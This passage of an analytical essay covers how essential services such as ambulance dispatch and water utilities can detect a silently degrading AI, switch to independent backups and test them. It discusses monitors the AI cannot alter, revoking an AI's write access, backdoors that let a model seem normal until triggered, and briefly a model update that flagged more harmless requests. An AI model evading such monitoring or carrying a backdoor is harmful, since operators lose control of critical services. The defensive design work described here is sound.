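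Bean recommended a specific duty to wilt towers, and the Australian Government (2024) agreed. It added that the same circumstances might not recur, partly because carriers were closing their 3G networks. DITRDCSA, the department responsible for communications, said in an opening statement to Parliament that wilting is now a legal obligation.

A second outage, on 18 September 2025, was caused by a different fault, but most emergency callers again failed to reach a working network. TelSoc's *News and Events*, an Australian telecommunications newsletter, describes Kerry Schott's independent review in detail. Before a firewall upgrade, Optus's contractor Nokia locked a call gateway without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then went through other gateways. But each emergency call needed a new registration, and the phone had to work out whether to try another gateway,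 another carrier or another radio technology. Of 605 emergency call attempts, 84 connected by another path within Optus, 66 connected through other carriers, and the rest never connected. Wilting would not have been the right response, because the towers could still carry ordinary calls.

Two earlier changes seem to have made this fallback worse. Optus had cut the time a phone spends on one attempt to 10 seconds, against 150 to 600 seconds on other networks, because one Google model had trouble reconnecting after a failed emergency call. Phones that got no response in that time then searched for 3G, which had been shut down, so the shutdown that removed the 2023 fault also added a delay. Schott found that many calls may take 40 to 60 seconds to reach another network, and thought people were unlikely to wait that long in silence, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay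 with emergency calling camp-on*.

Optus took more than 13 hours to notice the outage, then about 50 minutes to decide what to do and act. Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight, and alerts began within minutes. Nokia dismissed the first as a side effect of the planned work. Later checks showed call failures rising, but staff missed this. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service told it about the problem at 1:31 pm. It declared a major incident at 1:51 and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20, and service returned minutes later.

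Optus's monitoring missed the outage because it tracked a national total of emergency calls, which hid a failure in a few states. Between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm, five customers rang to say that they could not reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff escalated none of the reports because their script asked only about immediate danger. Telstra, which answers emergency calls for the whole country, did not notice the outage either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* quotes a Telstra submission saying that an extra 66 calls over 14 hours did not stand out. An automatic test call from each state every ten minutes would probably have found the fault before 1 am.

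The regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus Mobile to court in July 2026, alleging 1,005 contraventions. The court has not yet ruled. Another Optus outage on 11 September 2026 lasted 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*. It blocked 46 emergency calls, according to the headline of Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026).

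### Noticing an AI that still answers

An AI that degrades silently still appears to be working, like a tower that stays on air. The operator therefore has to check its answers, and there are three fairly cheap ways to do so.

The cheapest check is to set a *threshold* on the output. If the ambulance service's AI normally rates about 42% of calls as life-threatening, a day at 25% should raise an alarm. CISA and ASD's ACSC (the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre) recommend this kind of check in guidance on AI in operational technology. In their example, a statistical test looks for outliers in an AI's predictions of when equipment will need maintenance. But an AI could rate the wrong 42% of calls as life-threatening and still pass the check every day.

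*Known test cases* catch that. The service plays the AI recordings of old calls for which crews later established what was wrong with the patient, and counts the AI's errors. This works well when a supplier has changed the model, but badly when the fault is in the AI's input, such as a crackling phone line or an outdated street map, because a clean recording doesn't pass through either. The operator also has to replace the recordings from time to time, in case they end up in the AI's training data.

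*Comparison with a simple rule* uses today's calls. Suppose the service takes 2,000 calls a day, and a dispatcher opens each one with five fixed questions and ticks the answers. A small table of rules assigns a priority based on those answers, and the AI assigns its own after processing the whole call. Normally the two differ on 10% of calls, mostly because the AI uses details that the rules ignore. A monitor counts the differences in each batch of 100 calls, or 20 batches a day.

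Now suppose the AI gets worse, so that the two differ on 20% of calls, and that each extra difference is a call the AI has rated wrongly. These figures are invented, but given them, the binomial distribution shows what each alarm limit would cost:

| Differences per 100 calls that raise an alarm | False alarms per year | Average calls before the alarm, once the AI has got worse | Calls wrongly rated by then because of the decline |
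| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 or more | 530 | 109 | 11 |
| 18 or more | 73 | 137 | 14 |
| 20 or more | 14 | 185 | 19 |
| 22 or more | 2 | 289 | 29 |

The best limit in the table differs between services. Suppose real declines happen twice a year, the service switches to its backup at every alarm, and each false alarm delays 30 calls. Each year, raising the limit from 20 to 22 would then prevent about 365 delays but add about 21 wrong ratings. The higher limit is better only if a wrong rating does less harm than about 18 delays, which seems doubtful when the AI has rated a heart attack as a minor complaint.

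False alarms also tire the people who receive them. With a limit of 18, only about 2 alarms in 75 would be real, and after a few months of that, a supervisor might well dismiss the next one, as Nokia did. This is the reason for operators to follow the advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

The service can avoid part of the tradeoff by using the alarm to alert a supervisor instead of starting the switch to the backup. At a limit of 18, a supervisor would listen to a batch of disputed calls roughly every five days and order the switch only if the AI was wrong on most of them. Each review would take perhaps half an hour, and it works only if supervisors can still judge a call without the AI.

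A slow decline can still go undetected if the monitor keeps updating its baseline. If it compares each week with the week before, an AI that gets slightly worse every week will never trigger it. The 10% figure has to come from a fixed period when people had checked the AI's work, and someone should have to sign off on any change to it.

### Keeping the monitor independent of the AI

The comparison above works only because the dispatcher ticks the boxes. If the rules are applied to the AI's transcript of the call instead, and the AI writes "now breathing" where the caller said "not breathing", both the rules and the AI will produce the same wrong priority. The monitor will record no difference, so the operator's confidence will become more misplaced as the AI mishears more calls.

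A second AI model can assess things that no simple rule can, but it is likely to share some of the first AI's mistakes and so fail to catch them. The AI's own confidence score is a weaker check, since whatever makes the answer wrong can also make the score wrong. Either may be useful as an extra alarm, provided that the operator doesn't take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the AI is working properly.

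The monitor must also keep working when the AI, or the cloud account it runs in, stops working. As in a Simplex design, the AI should have no permission to change the monitor's limits. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so staff could think nothing is wrong. To prevent this, the monitor should regularly send a "still checking" message to a screen in the control room, and staff should treat a missing message as an alarm.

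### Starting the backup from clean records

Once someone decides to switch, the backup needs the current state of the service, and the obvious source is the state the AI was just using. This works after an ordinary outage, but after silent degradation or a compromise the state may be *contaminated*, meaning that it contains records, forecasts or settings that the failing AI wrote, and a backup that starts from them carries over their errors.

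Suppose the ambulance service's AI has been rating heart attacks too low. When the dispatchers take over, their screen lists 40 open calls in the AI's order of priority. If they work down the list, the AI's mistakes will still determine who waits, even though the AI is off. The dispatchers could ring the callers back and ask the five questions again. At a minute per call, six dispatchers would need about seven minutes for all 40. They should start at the bottom of the list, because the underrated heart attacks are there.

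They also need to know which ambulances are free. If the AI kept that list, one dispatcher can radio 20 crews at half a minute each and have a new list in ten minutes. Manual checks like this are slow but don't depend on the AI. At the water utility, operators would read the gauge at the reservoir instead of the level on the AI's display, which may be a forecast or a smoothed figure. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI's output using alternative sensors, such as vibration, temperature, voltage and the human senses. If the AI corrects sensor readings before storing them, the operator should store the raw readings as well.

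Records that staff cannot ask for again, such as a year of patient notes, need dated copies so that staff can restore one from before the AI began to fail. That may be long before anyone noticed. In the worked example, the alarm came after 185 calls on average, so a copy two hours old could already contain errors, and a slower decline might have begun weeks earlier. One practical scheme is to keep hourly copies for a day, daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year, about 66 in total. At least some of them should be stored where the AI cannot access them.

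Old copies can also be dangerous because they lack recent entries. A medicine list from last month has none of the AI's recent mistakes, but it also lacks the penicillin allergy that a nurse recorded yesterday. The operator can keep what people wrote and set aside what the AI wrote only if the records show which is which. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise logging an AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. With such a log, a hospital can mark every AI-written entry since a chosen date as unconfirmed and leave the rest alone. This won't catch entries that clinicians copied from the AI's suggestions.

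Someone must also check that the AI has stopped writing to the database behind the dispatchers' screens. It may keep updating the database after it disappears from the screens, so the switch has to include revoking its write access.

The backup then has to keep running, possibly for weeks. Staff should record each decision, when it was made and who made it, since the AI will later need this information. The person in charge should also set regular times to decide whether the current backup is still the right one. A second AI supplier or a tired night shift may be the best choice for the first six hours but a poor one for the second day.

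### What the official guidance says about bypass and authority

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance with seven other agencies, and the nine together come from seven countries. It is voluntary. It covers the whole life of an AI system in operational technology, and several of its recommendations bear on the switch:

- Any process that uses AI should have a fail-safe that reverts to traditional automation or to manual operation.
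- Operators should set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety.
- Safety and incident procedures should say how to bypass or replace the AI.
- Contracts should specify when AI features can be turned off, with the control in the operator's hands and not the vendor's.
- AI should have only limited active control of equipment without a person in the loop.

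Under the guidance, humans are responsible for functional safety, and language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The guidance also warns that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a reason not to rely on a supervisor to step in at the last moment.

The guidance leaves each operator to set the thresholds and decide who may order a bypass. This is probably unavoidable in a document meant for both dams and traffic lights, but an operator could follow every recommendation on paper and still have no one on the night shift with the authority to turn the AI off.

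*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of oversight by how much a person is involved and suggests where to use each. The last column applies this scheme to the switch.

| Mode | What the person does | Suggested use | What it means for the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds | The switch must be automatic |
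| On the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance, steady running | Someone has to notice in time |
| In the loop | Approves each high-impact action beforehand | Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Nothing happens until a person agrees |
| In command | Sets goals, limits and escalation thresholds | Crises and disaster recovery | Leaders decide in advance when to switch |

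Sharma and Pursiainen think the crucial difference is whether a person is on the loop, where they can stop the AI, or in the loop, where the AI has to wait for their approval. They expect systems to move between modes or use several at once, and do not think an operator should choose one permanently. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trials, so it gives no evidence on how well people perform in any mode.

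Airline pilots' attention drifted in the simulator study, which gives some reason to doubt the on-the-loop mode in particular. An operator who relies on that mode would benefit from adding an automatic alarm. In-the-loop approval has a related weakness, because a dispatcher who approves 300 AI decisions in a shift, nearly all of them right, may soon approve the wrong ones too.

Switching to the backup and switching back seem to call for different levels of human control. Leaving the AI is urgent, and waiting for approval would prolong the harm, so an automatic trigger or one person's order should be enough. Returning to the AI is seldom urgent. Sharma and Pursiainen keep a human in the loop when restoring service, because errors there can do major physical, social or environmental harm.

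### Who may order the switch

The most senior person in the control room at the time is usually best placed to order the switch. At the ambulance service that is the shift supervisor, who can hear that the AI's choices are going wrong and can start the dispatchers working by hand. She should be able to give the order without first explaining the fault, which may take days. Her authority has to be in writing and cover the hours when no manager is awake.

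Supervisors will hesitate to switch to the backup if they could be fired for doing so needlessly. The operator can promise not to punish a mistaken order given in good faith, and can give supervisors a list of conditions that justify switching. The list has to be short. Schott wrote of one of Optus's crisis manuals that "in a crisis no one is going to examine or read over 40 pages".

This freedom should be narrower where the switch itself is dangerous. Dispatchers are much slower when they work on paper, so switching off the AI at the busiest time could delay more patients than a mild decline in its performance would harm. The supervisor's instructions might let her switch alone if the AI has stopped or is plainly wrong, but require her to call a duty manager if it is only somewhat worse than usual. If the manager doesn't answer within five minutes, the supervisor decides.

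People outside the control room often see the failure first, as the five Optus customers and the ambulance service did. They cannot order the switch to the backup, but they need a phone number that reaches someone who can. A contractor who operates the equipment also has to know whose order to follow. Governments may also have legal powers to stop an AI, and control room staff should know in advance how to confirm that a government order is genuine.

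### What to require before the AI returns

Pressure to bring the AI back starts almost at once, because the backup is slower and its staff are tired. Someone other than the manager who answers for the cost of the outage should therefore decide when to switch back, based on evidence that the operator listed beforehand.

Before switching back to the AI, the operator should look for the cause of the problem, because an AI that got worse and then recovered for no known reason may get worse again. If a serious effort doesn't find the cause, the operator can still go back, but with tighter alarm limits and the backup fully staffed for longer. The operator should also check whether the supplier changed the AI during the repair, because old test results no longer apply to a changed system. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, came back with a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests.

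The next step is to test the AI away from the live service. For any new AI system, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on test equipment and moving to the real process only after enough testing. The tests should include both the cases the AI got wrong and new ones, because a repair may fix little beyond the reported examples.

The AI can then run *in shadow*, rating live calls while the dispatchers make every decision without seeing its ratings. A simple formula helps to decide how long this should last. If the AI makes no error in *n* cases, the operator can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the AI underrates fewer than 1 in 100 life-threatening calls, the service needs 300 such calls without a miss. It receives about 830 life-threatening calls a day, so that takes around nine hours. For an emergency that accounts for only 1 call in 200, the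 same assurance takes 30 days, and testing the AI on recordings of past calls would be quicker. In either case, the service has to check the ratings against what the crews found, because dispatchers make mistakes too.

After an attacker has compromised the AI, good results in shadow are weaker evidence that it is safe to use again. Sharma and Pursiainen note that an attacker can plant a backdoor that lets a model seem normal until a trigger activates it, and no number of ordinary calls will reveal the backdoor. The operator then has to replace the AI or rebuild it from a copy made before the intrusion, with new passwords.

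The records also have to be ready. If dispatchers handled 900 calls a day on paper and staff need three minutes to type in each one, every day of the outage leaves 45 hours of typing. The AI can start before staff have finished, but it must first have every open call and the current location of every ambulance, or it will send crews who are already busy.

The last stage is to return calls to the AI gradually, perhaps starting with the least urgent calls or a single district. As with the water tank's monitor, the limits for staying with the AI during this period should be stricter than those that triggered the switch to the backup. The extra dispatchers should stay on shift until the AI has worked properly through at least one busy evening.

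## Testing whether the independence is real

An ambulance service that has just brought its AI back knows that its backup coped with one outage, but not whether it would cope with an outage from another cause. The usual test, switching off the main system to see whether the backup takes over, can mislead. If NERL's engineers had switched off their main flight-plan processor on 27 August 2023, the standby would presumably have taken over at once, and they would have recorded a success. When the main processor failed the next day, the standby did take over at once, but it then stopped because of the same flight plan that had stopped the main processor.

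A test of this kind measures how often the backup fails when somebody turns off a healthy primary system. The operator needs to know how often it fails when the primary has failed for a real reason:

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backup fails, given that the primary has failed)

In the fault tree example, the ambulance dispatchers' screen uses the same login service and cloud region as the AI. If the ambulance service turns off the AI at a random hour, the chance that the login service or the region is also down is 0.0007, so it would expect to encounter that problem less than once in a thousand drills. If a tester disables the login service on purpose, the problem appears within minutes. A *switch-off test* therefore has to remove both the AI and whatever the AI relies on, and run the ambulance service without them.

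### Six tests, from the cheapest to the strongest

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | What counts as a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document audit | Shared items in contracts, diagrams, account lists and rotas | Anything nobody wrote down, or that two teams list under different names | One item that can stop both systems, or a supplier that won't answer |
| Diversity assessment | Similar technology, designs or authors | Shared power, logins, networks and staff | No real difference between the systems for a cause the backup should survive |
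| AI switched off alone | Too few staff, missing forms, a slow handover | Everything else the AI relies on, because it still works | Output below the minimum service, a late start, or anyone consulting the AI |
| Supplier and cloud cut off | Hidden links to logins, data and licences | Links that matter only after days | Any part of the backup that stops or waits for an outside connection |
| Full isolation for days | Expired logins, empty fuel tanks, tired staff, repairs that need the vendor | Problems that take weeks, and how much staff prepared | A day below the minimum service, or a reconnection to keep going |
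| Cold start without warning | Whether the people on shift can start the backup from nothing | Rare causes that nobody thought to remove | Minimum service not reached in the time allowed |

The operator should put numbers on the last column before the test, because a poor result is easy to excuse afterwards. The load during the test matters as much as the limit. Three out-of-practice dispatchers who can handle 18 calls an hour by hand would pass at four in the morning, when perhaps 15 come in, and fail badly at a busy time. If the service can only test at night, it can add recorded calls until the load matches the minimum service.

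Switching the AI off cleanly is also easier on staff than many real failures, because everyone knows it is gone. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for reviewers of digital systems at US nuclear plants, notes that if safety equipment starts only partly while the display reports success, operators may take longer to sort it out than if nothing had started. Testers can imitate this kind of hidden failure in a training room by changing one in five of the AI's priorities on recorded calls, then time how long the supervisor takes to object.

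To cut off the supplier and the cloud, staff block their addresses at the firewall, disable the main staff directory and then restart the backup's computers. The restart is easy to skip, but without it the backup may work throughout a two-hour test and then lock everyone out the next morning, because many programs store a login or licence for hours or days.

Isolation for several days catches these delayed problems only if they appear during the test. A licence that checks in every 30 days would keep working through a three-day test. Engineers can look for such limits by moving the clock forward on a spare copy of the backup. They have to calculate how long stocks and staffing would last, since hardly any operator will isolate itself for three months as a test.

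In a cold-start test, the backup is off, its staff are doing something else, and nobody on shift knows that the test is coming. This is dangerous on a live emergency service, so the ambulance service could limit the test to one district, or use a spare control room and recorded calls, with an observer who can stop it at any moment. The observer should stop the test if patients are at risk, but the service should still record a fail.

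### The nuclear regulator's diversity score

Assessing diversity usually depends on an expert's opinion. The most detailed attempt to quantify it is the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010). US plants already had a method for deciding whether a digital safety system needed a different backup, but no agreed way to decide how much difference was enough, so approval depended on the judgement of the regulator's staff.

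The method compares two systems on 25 criteria, which it sorts into seven groups called attributes:

| Attribute | Weight | Difference that earns the most points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 1.000 | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital |
| Signal | 0.867 | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects |
| Logic | 0.733 | Different algorithms and program structure |
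| Life cycle | 0.683 | Different companies designing the systems |
| Logic processing equipment | 0.644 | Different processing architectures |
| Function | 0.600 | Different mechanisms for achieving safety |
| Equipment manufacturer | 0.250 | Different makers of fundamentally different equipment |

Within each attribute, the criteria run from most to least effective. If there are N of them, the one in position r earns

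(N − r + 1) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + N)

points. Three criteria therefore earn 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167, and four earn 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The assessor adds up the points for the criteria that the two systems meet, multiplies each attribute's total by its weight, and puts the results together:

score = (100 ÷ 271) × sum of (attribute weight × points earned)

The 271 is the average raw score of 15 real designs and published positions from nuclear power and other industries. A pair of systems passes if its score is at least 1.0, meaning it is at least as diverse as that average.

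In the report's worked example, a reactor's protection system uses microprocessors. The system gets credit because its parts use different mechanisms and measure different quantities, but they all use one technology, and it scores 0.56. The score rises to 1.28 when the plant adds an analogue system from another company, which monitors the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure.

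By the report's weights, a single entry, "different technologies", accounts for 0.90 of that 1.28. When the assessor marks it, the worksheet automatically credits twelve other criteria, such as different designers and different timing, because systems that use different technologies usually differ in these ways too. The assessor is supposed to remove any automatic credit that doesn't apply, for example if one company made both systems.

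In an invented example, an ambulance service's rule-based backup software comes from a different company than its AI, uses different logic and works from the answers to a dispatcher's five questions instead of the sound of the call. If the assessor decides that a table of rules and a neural network are different approaches within digital technology, the automatic credits apply and the pair scores 1.02. If the assessor treats them only as different architectures, the pair scores 0.53. The method predates this kind of AI and includes no guidance on which classification to use.

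The attribute weights are also open to doubt. They are based on how often the 15 designs used each kind of diversity, on the assumption that engineers most often use what works best. But engineers may also choose what is cheap or familiar. Because the pass mark is an average, some of the designs used to calculate it must fail. The report is also inconsistent about the average, giving it as 259 and 286 in other places. Using 286 would lower the ambulance service's score from 1.02 to 0.96, which is a fail.

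None of the 25 criteria covers a shared login service, power supply or cloud region, so the rule-based software could score well above 1.0 and still stop at the same moment as the AI. The 2024 guidance covers shared dependencies separately. Reviewers should check that diverse parts share no power supplies, memory or communications modules whose failure could defeat the safety function, and no maintenance tools that could damage both. By that standard, using one AI tool to patch both the primary system and the backup would count against them. The NRC also says that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that it should not be the sole basis for accepting a design. Most operators will find the 25 criteria more useful as a list of questions than as a way to calculate a total score.

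### What drills without a failure can prove

Passing a drill is good news, but it supports a weaker claim than most people expect. Suppose the backup fails in any one drill with probability p, and that the drills don't influence each other. It passes n drills in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

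| Drills in a row without a failure | Failure probability that 95% confidence can rule out | Time needed at one drill a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Above 95% | 1 month |
| 12 | Above 22% | 1 year |
| 59 | Above 5% | 5 years |
| 299 | Above 1% | 25 years |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | 250 years |

A backup that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance of passing every monthly drill for a year. A single failure raises the number of drills needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473.

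Even these figures are too optimistic, because real drills are seldom statistically independent. If the service always tests on a Tuesday morning with the same shift, it learns a lot about that shift from twelve drills and almost nothing about the others. If one of its five shifts can't run the backup at all, and the service picks a shift at random each month, there is still about a 7% chance that it won't test that shift in a whole year.

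Joint failures are even harder to test for. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of demands without a failure. Drills can't supply these demands, because in a drill someone makes the primary fail on purpose, without the flood, bad update or stolen password that would cause the failure in real life and might also disable the backup.

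Many questions about independence have an answer that stays the same until somebody changes the system. For example, one test with the login service disabled shows whether the dispatchers' screen needs it, and a second test the next day adds very little. Whether enough trained dispatchers turn up on a given night depends on chance, so only repeated drills can measure it. An operator should therefore reserve repeated drills for testing people and check equipment with audits and single, targeted tests.

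A claim that joint failures are rare rests mainly on structural evidence, meaning facts about how the systems are built. The operator lists the causes that could stop both the AI system and its backup, shows which of them the backup would survive, and estimates how often the rest occur. The list is the weak point, because nobody can test for a cause that nobody has thought of. The operator therefore has to judge how large an allowance to add for unknown causes, as Littlewood and Rushby did with their term C.

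The simplest backups can be tested completely. The NRC lets a plant rule out hidden design faults by testing alone if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode. The tested system must also accurately represent the one in the plant. A table of rules that takes five yes-or-no answers at once has 32 possible inputs, which an engineer could check in an afternoon, but nobody can list every emergency call that an AI might hear. According to the guidance, all but a few relatively simple digital systems are too complex to test fully.

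### Trials with published results

Power companies have long tested backups for the case in which everything else has failed. Most large power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout the grid has to restart from *blackstart* units, which don't. In 2018, US utilities already had to test that these units start, but a unit that starts might still fail to energize the equipment the restoration plan needs. A joint study that year by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, examined whether utilities should test for this too.

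Some utilities had already expanded their tests and used what they learned to improve their restoration plans, computer models of the grid and drills, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*. Their experience suggests that stronger tests are useful, but it doesn't show how often a backup that passes the basic test fails the stronger one.

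The same line of research has found shared dependencies that an ordinary start-up test would miss. The equipment that delivers gas to a gas-fired unit, for instance, may need electricity. According to Power Magazine, the 2018 study warned that a blackstart unit with only one fuel, no storage and no firm supply contract could cause trouble during a restart. A later study of Texas in extreme cold, which staff presented to FERC, concluded that the gas and electricity industries need to plan a restart together.

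In response, WECC (2025), which oversees the reliability of the western grid, advises those who write restoration plans to consider regularly testing whether units with an alternate fuel can start on it, in extreme cold where practical. Where winter tests aren't feasible, it accepts tabletop exercises, which can expose a missing step in a procedure but won't reveal a frozen valve. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a staff study of the two largest grids on the continent, also examines blackstart readiness.

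FERC (2017), working with NERC, considered what happens to a grid restart if control rooms lose SCADA, the system they use to monitor and operate distant equipment. This is the closest this work comes to removing AI. An AI that helps run a grid would normally get its data through SCADA, so a restart exercise with SCADA switched off would probably remove the AI too. Staff would also lose more than they would in an AI failure, which makes the exercise a demanding test for them.

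Hospitals publish less evidence that helps here. The planned overnight shutdown described earlier involved real patients, but every department knew the date in advance. Even if all 22 prescriptions and test orders were correct, that would rule out only an error rate above about 13%. The cyberattack on Hillel Yaffe is better evidence of how a hospital works without computers, because the hospital didn't choose the date.

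The UK's financial rules on impact tolerances already apply to AI, according to Shelby, so firms should be including AI in their scenario tests. No bank or insurer seems to have published the results of a test that removed AI from an important service.

There seem to be no published results from any exercise in 2025 or 2026 that removed the AI from an essential service and measured how well the service ran without it. The pilot assessments under CI Fortify concern isolation from outside connections, which is related to running without AI but not the same. Claims that an operator could manage without its AI therefore rest on analogy and unpublished tests.

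Operators could fill part of this gap without running any exercises, because AI services fail often enough to test the backups. An uptime of 99.4% means about 13 hours of outage every 90 days. An operator that records when each outage began, when the backup took over and how much it delivered will have evidence from real failures, which drills can't provide. If several operators pooled their records, they would have a useful number of cases much sooner than any of them could alone. Most outages are short, however, so the records would provide little evidence about the second week of a long one.

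### What testers cannot see

Some vendors won't name their suppliers. The operator can watch which addresses a product contacts over a month, but this reveals only the first link, because a connection to the vendor's server looks the same whatever AI model or cloud region lies behind it. A better option is a contract that requires the vendor to cut off its AI supplier as a test while the operator watches. A vendor may refuse, particularly if the operator is a small customer, and the operator then has to count the dependency as shared.

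Test results can also go out of date quickly when a system uses AI, because a supplier can replace a rented model the day after the test. Shelby points out that some AI systems give different answers to identical inputs. If the AI and the backup disagree during a test, the testers may not be able to reproduce the disagreement, so they have to run each case several times and report how often the two disagree.

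The assessors may also depend on AI. If a consultant uses a model to compare the two dependency lists, and the same model helped write them, it may miss the same dependencies again. The operator can test any assessor, human or AI, by planting known faults. Suppose the operator hides 20 shared dependencies in a copy of the diagrams, and the assessor finds 15 of them along with 6 real ones. A detection rate of 75% suggests that there were about 8 real ones, so about 2 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because the planted faults were probably easier to spot than the real ones.

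Staff naturally prepare when they know the date of a test. Managers add people to the shift, someone prints fresh forms, and the one dispatcher who remembers the old maps swaps her day off. These preparations are honest, but they mean the test shows how the service performs at its best. The operator can pick the date at random within a three-month window and compare the number of staff present with the number on an ordinary rota. It can also alternate announced and unannounced tests. If dispatchers handle 45 calls an hour when they know the date and 30 when they don't, the plan should assume 30.

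### When to test again

A test with a fixed answer stays valid until something changes, so changes should decide when to repeat it. A sensible rule is that after any change, the operator repeats the cheapest test that would reveal a fault from that change:

| What has changed | Test to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| The AI model, its version or its instructions | Both systems on past cases with known answers, then the AI switched off alone |
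| The cloud region, login service, network or a supplier | Supplier and cloud cut off, with a restart |
| The backup's own software, equipment or licences | A restart and a working session in isolation |
| A tenth of the trained staff, or the shift pattern | Cold start without warning |
| Nothing that anyone has reported for three months | Supplier and cloud cut off, with a restart |

The last row is there because operators don't hear about every change. Suppose small changes create a new dependency shared by the backup and primary systems about once a year on average, and the operator removes it as soon as a test finds it. With one test a year, the backup would have a hidden shared dependency about 37% of the time. Testing every three months would cut that to about 12%, and testing every month to about 4%. Short monthly tests therefore reduce this problem more than a long annual exercise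 does, but only the longer exercise will show whether staff can keep going for days.

Skills need their own testing schedule, because they fade even when nothing changes. The quarterly practice sessions described earlier can double as tests if someone records the scores.

### Proving the human fallback before the AI takes control

Some people who work on AI safety propose that before an institution gives an AI control of an essential service, it should have to show that people can run the service without the AI. In one version, they must do so for 72 hours, under stress and within agreed limits on errors. The institution would report how quickly staff reached safe manual control, how many errors they made and what share of them had taken part in drills without AI.

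The test is easiest to run before the AI arrives, while staff still do the work by hand. Testing then also gives a baseline, which the simulator study of airline pilots lacked. A service that fails the test can keep working as it does now while it fixes the problem.

Seventy-two hours is rather arbitrary. It is longer than most outages, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted nineteen days. It also gives little statistical assurance, because nine eight-hour shifts without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 28% per shift. Proof of independence would still have to rely on an audit and on targeted tests of what the two systems share.

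The word "human" may be too narrow. People never balanced a power grid within milliseconds, so requiring them to do it would ban useful automation without making anyone safer. A relief valve or a small rule-based program should count if it keeps the service at its minimum. The test is also unfair to services that are already understaffed. An ambulance service with too few dispatchers to answer every call would fail, and would have to do without an AI that might save some of its patients. It would be more reasonable to ask such a service to show that it can still do by hand what it does today.

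A more basic difficulty is that an institution can pass the test and later become dependent on the AI. The AI gives it reasons to cut posts and lets the remaining staff lose practice, so a pass in the first year is weak evidence that it would pass in the fourth. A rule could require repeated tests and take control away from the AI if the institution fails, but that threat would not be believable. A failure would show that the institution can't run the service without the AI, so everyone involved would know that switching it off would cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

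A penalty that grows in steps would be easier to enforce. After the first failed test, the institution could not cut more posts or give the AI new tasks. After a second, it would have to hire and train people by a fixed date, and hand work back to them one district at a time as they passed the test. The institution and its regulator should agree on these steps before the AI takes over, while the institution can still decide not to buy it.

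## Costs, legal duties and the case against

An operator that has proved it can run without AI must keep paying for that ability, in most years with nothing to show for it. The imaginary water utility needs nine more operators to run all 40 of its sites by hand. At an assumed $100,000 each, they cost $0.9 million a year. Suppose that without them, losing the AI for three months would leave 40,000 people without piped water and cost $30 million, or $750 a person. If the nine operators always prevented that loss, they would be worth their pay whenever the yearly probability of losing the AI for that long was above

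$0.9 million ÷ $30 million = 3%

or about once in 33 years.

### Why operators spend too little

The utility's customers would bear most of the $30 million loss. Suppose the utility loses $3 million in water sales and tanker hire, while its customers lose $27 million through closed businesses, bottled water and illness. Counting only its own losses, the utility breaks even if the annual probability is 0.9 ÷ 3, or 30%. If the true probability is between 3% and 30%, the town as a whole gains from employing the nine operators, but the utility loses money.

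A manager who cuts the nine posts will also probably look prudent. At a yearly probability of 5%, there is a 77% chance that the AI will run for five years without such a loss, and the cut saves $4.5 million in that time. Competition adds to the pressure to cut, because a bank that keeps staff for manual checks has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers can't tell the two apart until the AI fails.

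Some indirect evidence points to underinvestment. IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 298 heads of IT infrastructure. In the past year, 95% of their organisations had had at least one incident involving an AI agent, but only 15% had automatic circuit breakers to stop an agent that runs out of control. The survey doesn't show how many organisations lack a backup, because a circuit breaker stops an AI without replacing it. Gartner also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells advice on such problems.

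Those who would benefit from a backup can also wait for someone else to pay for it. In 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter calling for more government funding for cyber defence and for infrastructure operators to be given advanced AI. According to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), the companies made no financial commitments in the letter.

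### When the backup may fail too

The 3% figure assumes a backup that always works. If it works with probability r when the AI has gone, the utility breaks even at a yearly probability of

p = C ÷ (r × L)

where C is the yearly cost of the backup and L is the loss it would prevent. The value of r has to come from switch-off tests.

The nine operators are also not equally valuable. The first three would let the utility supply its South zone, the next two would add East, and the last four would add Hills:

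| Next operators hired | Zone added | People | Loss prevented | Break-even if the backup always works | If it works 4 times in 5 | If it works half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | South | 20,000 | $15 million | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 2 | East | 12,000 | $9 million | 2.2% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
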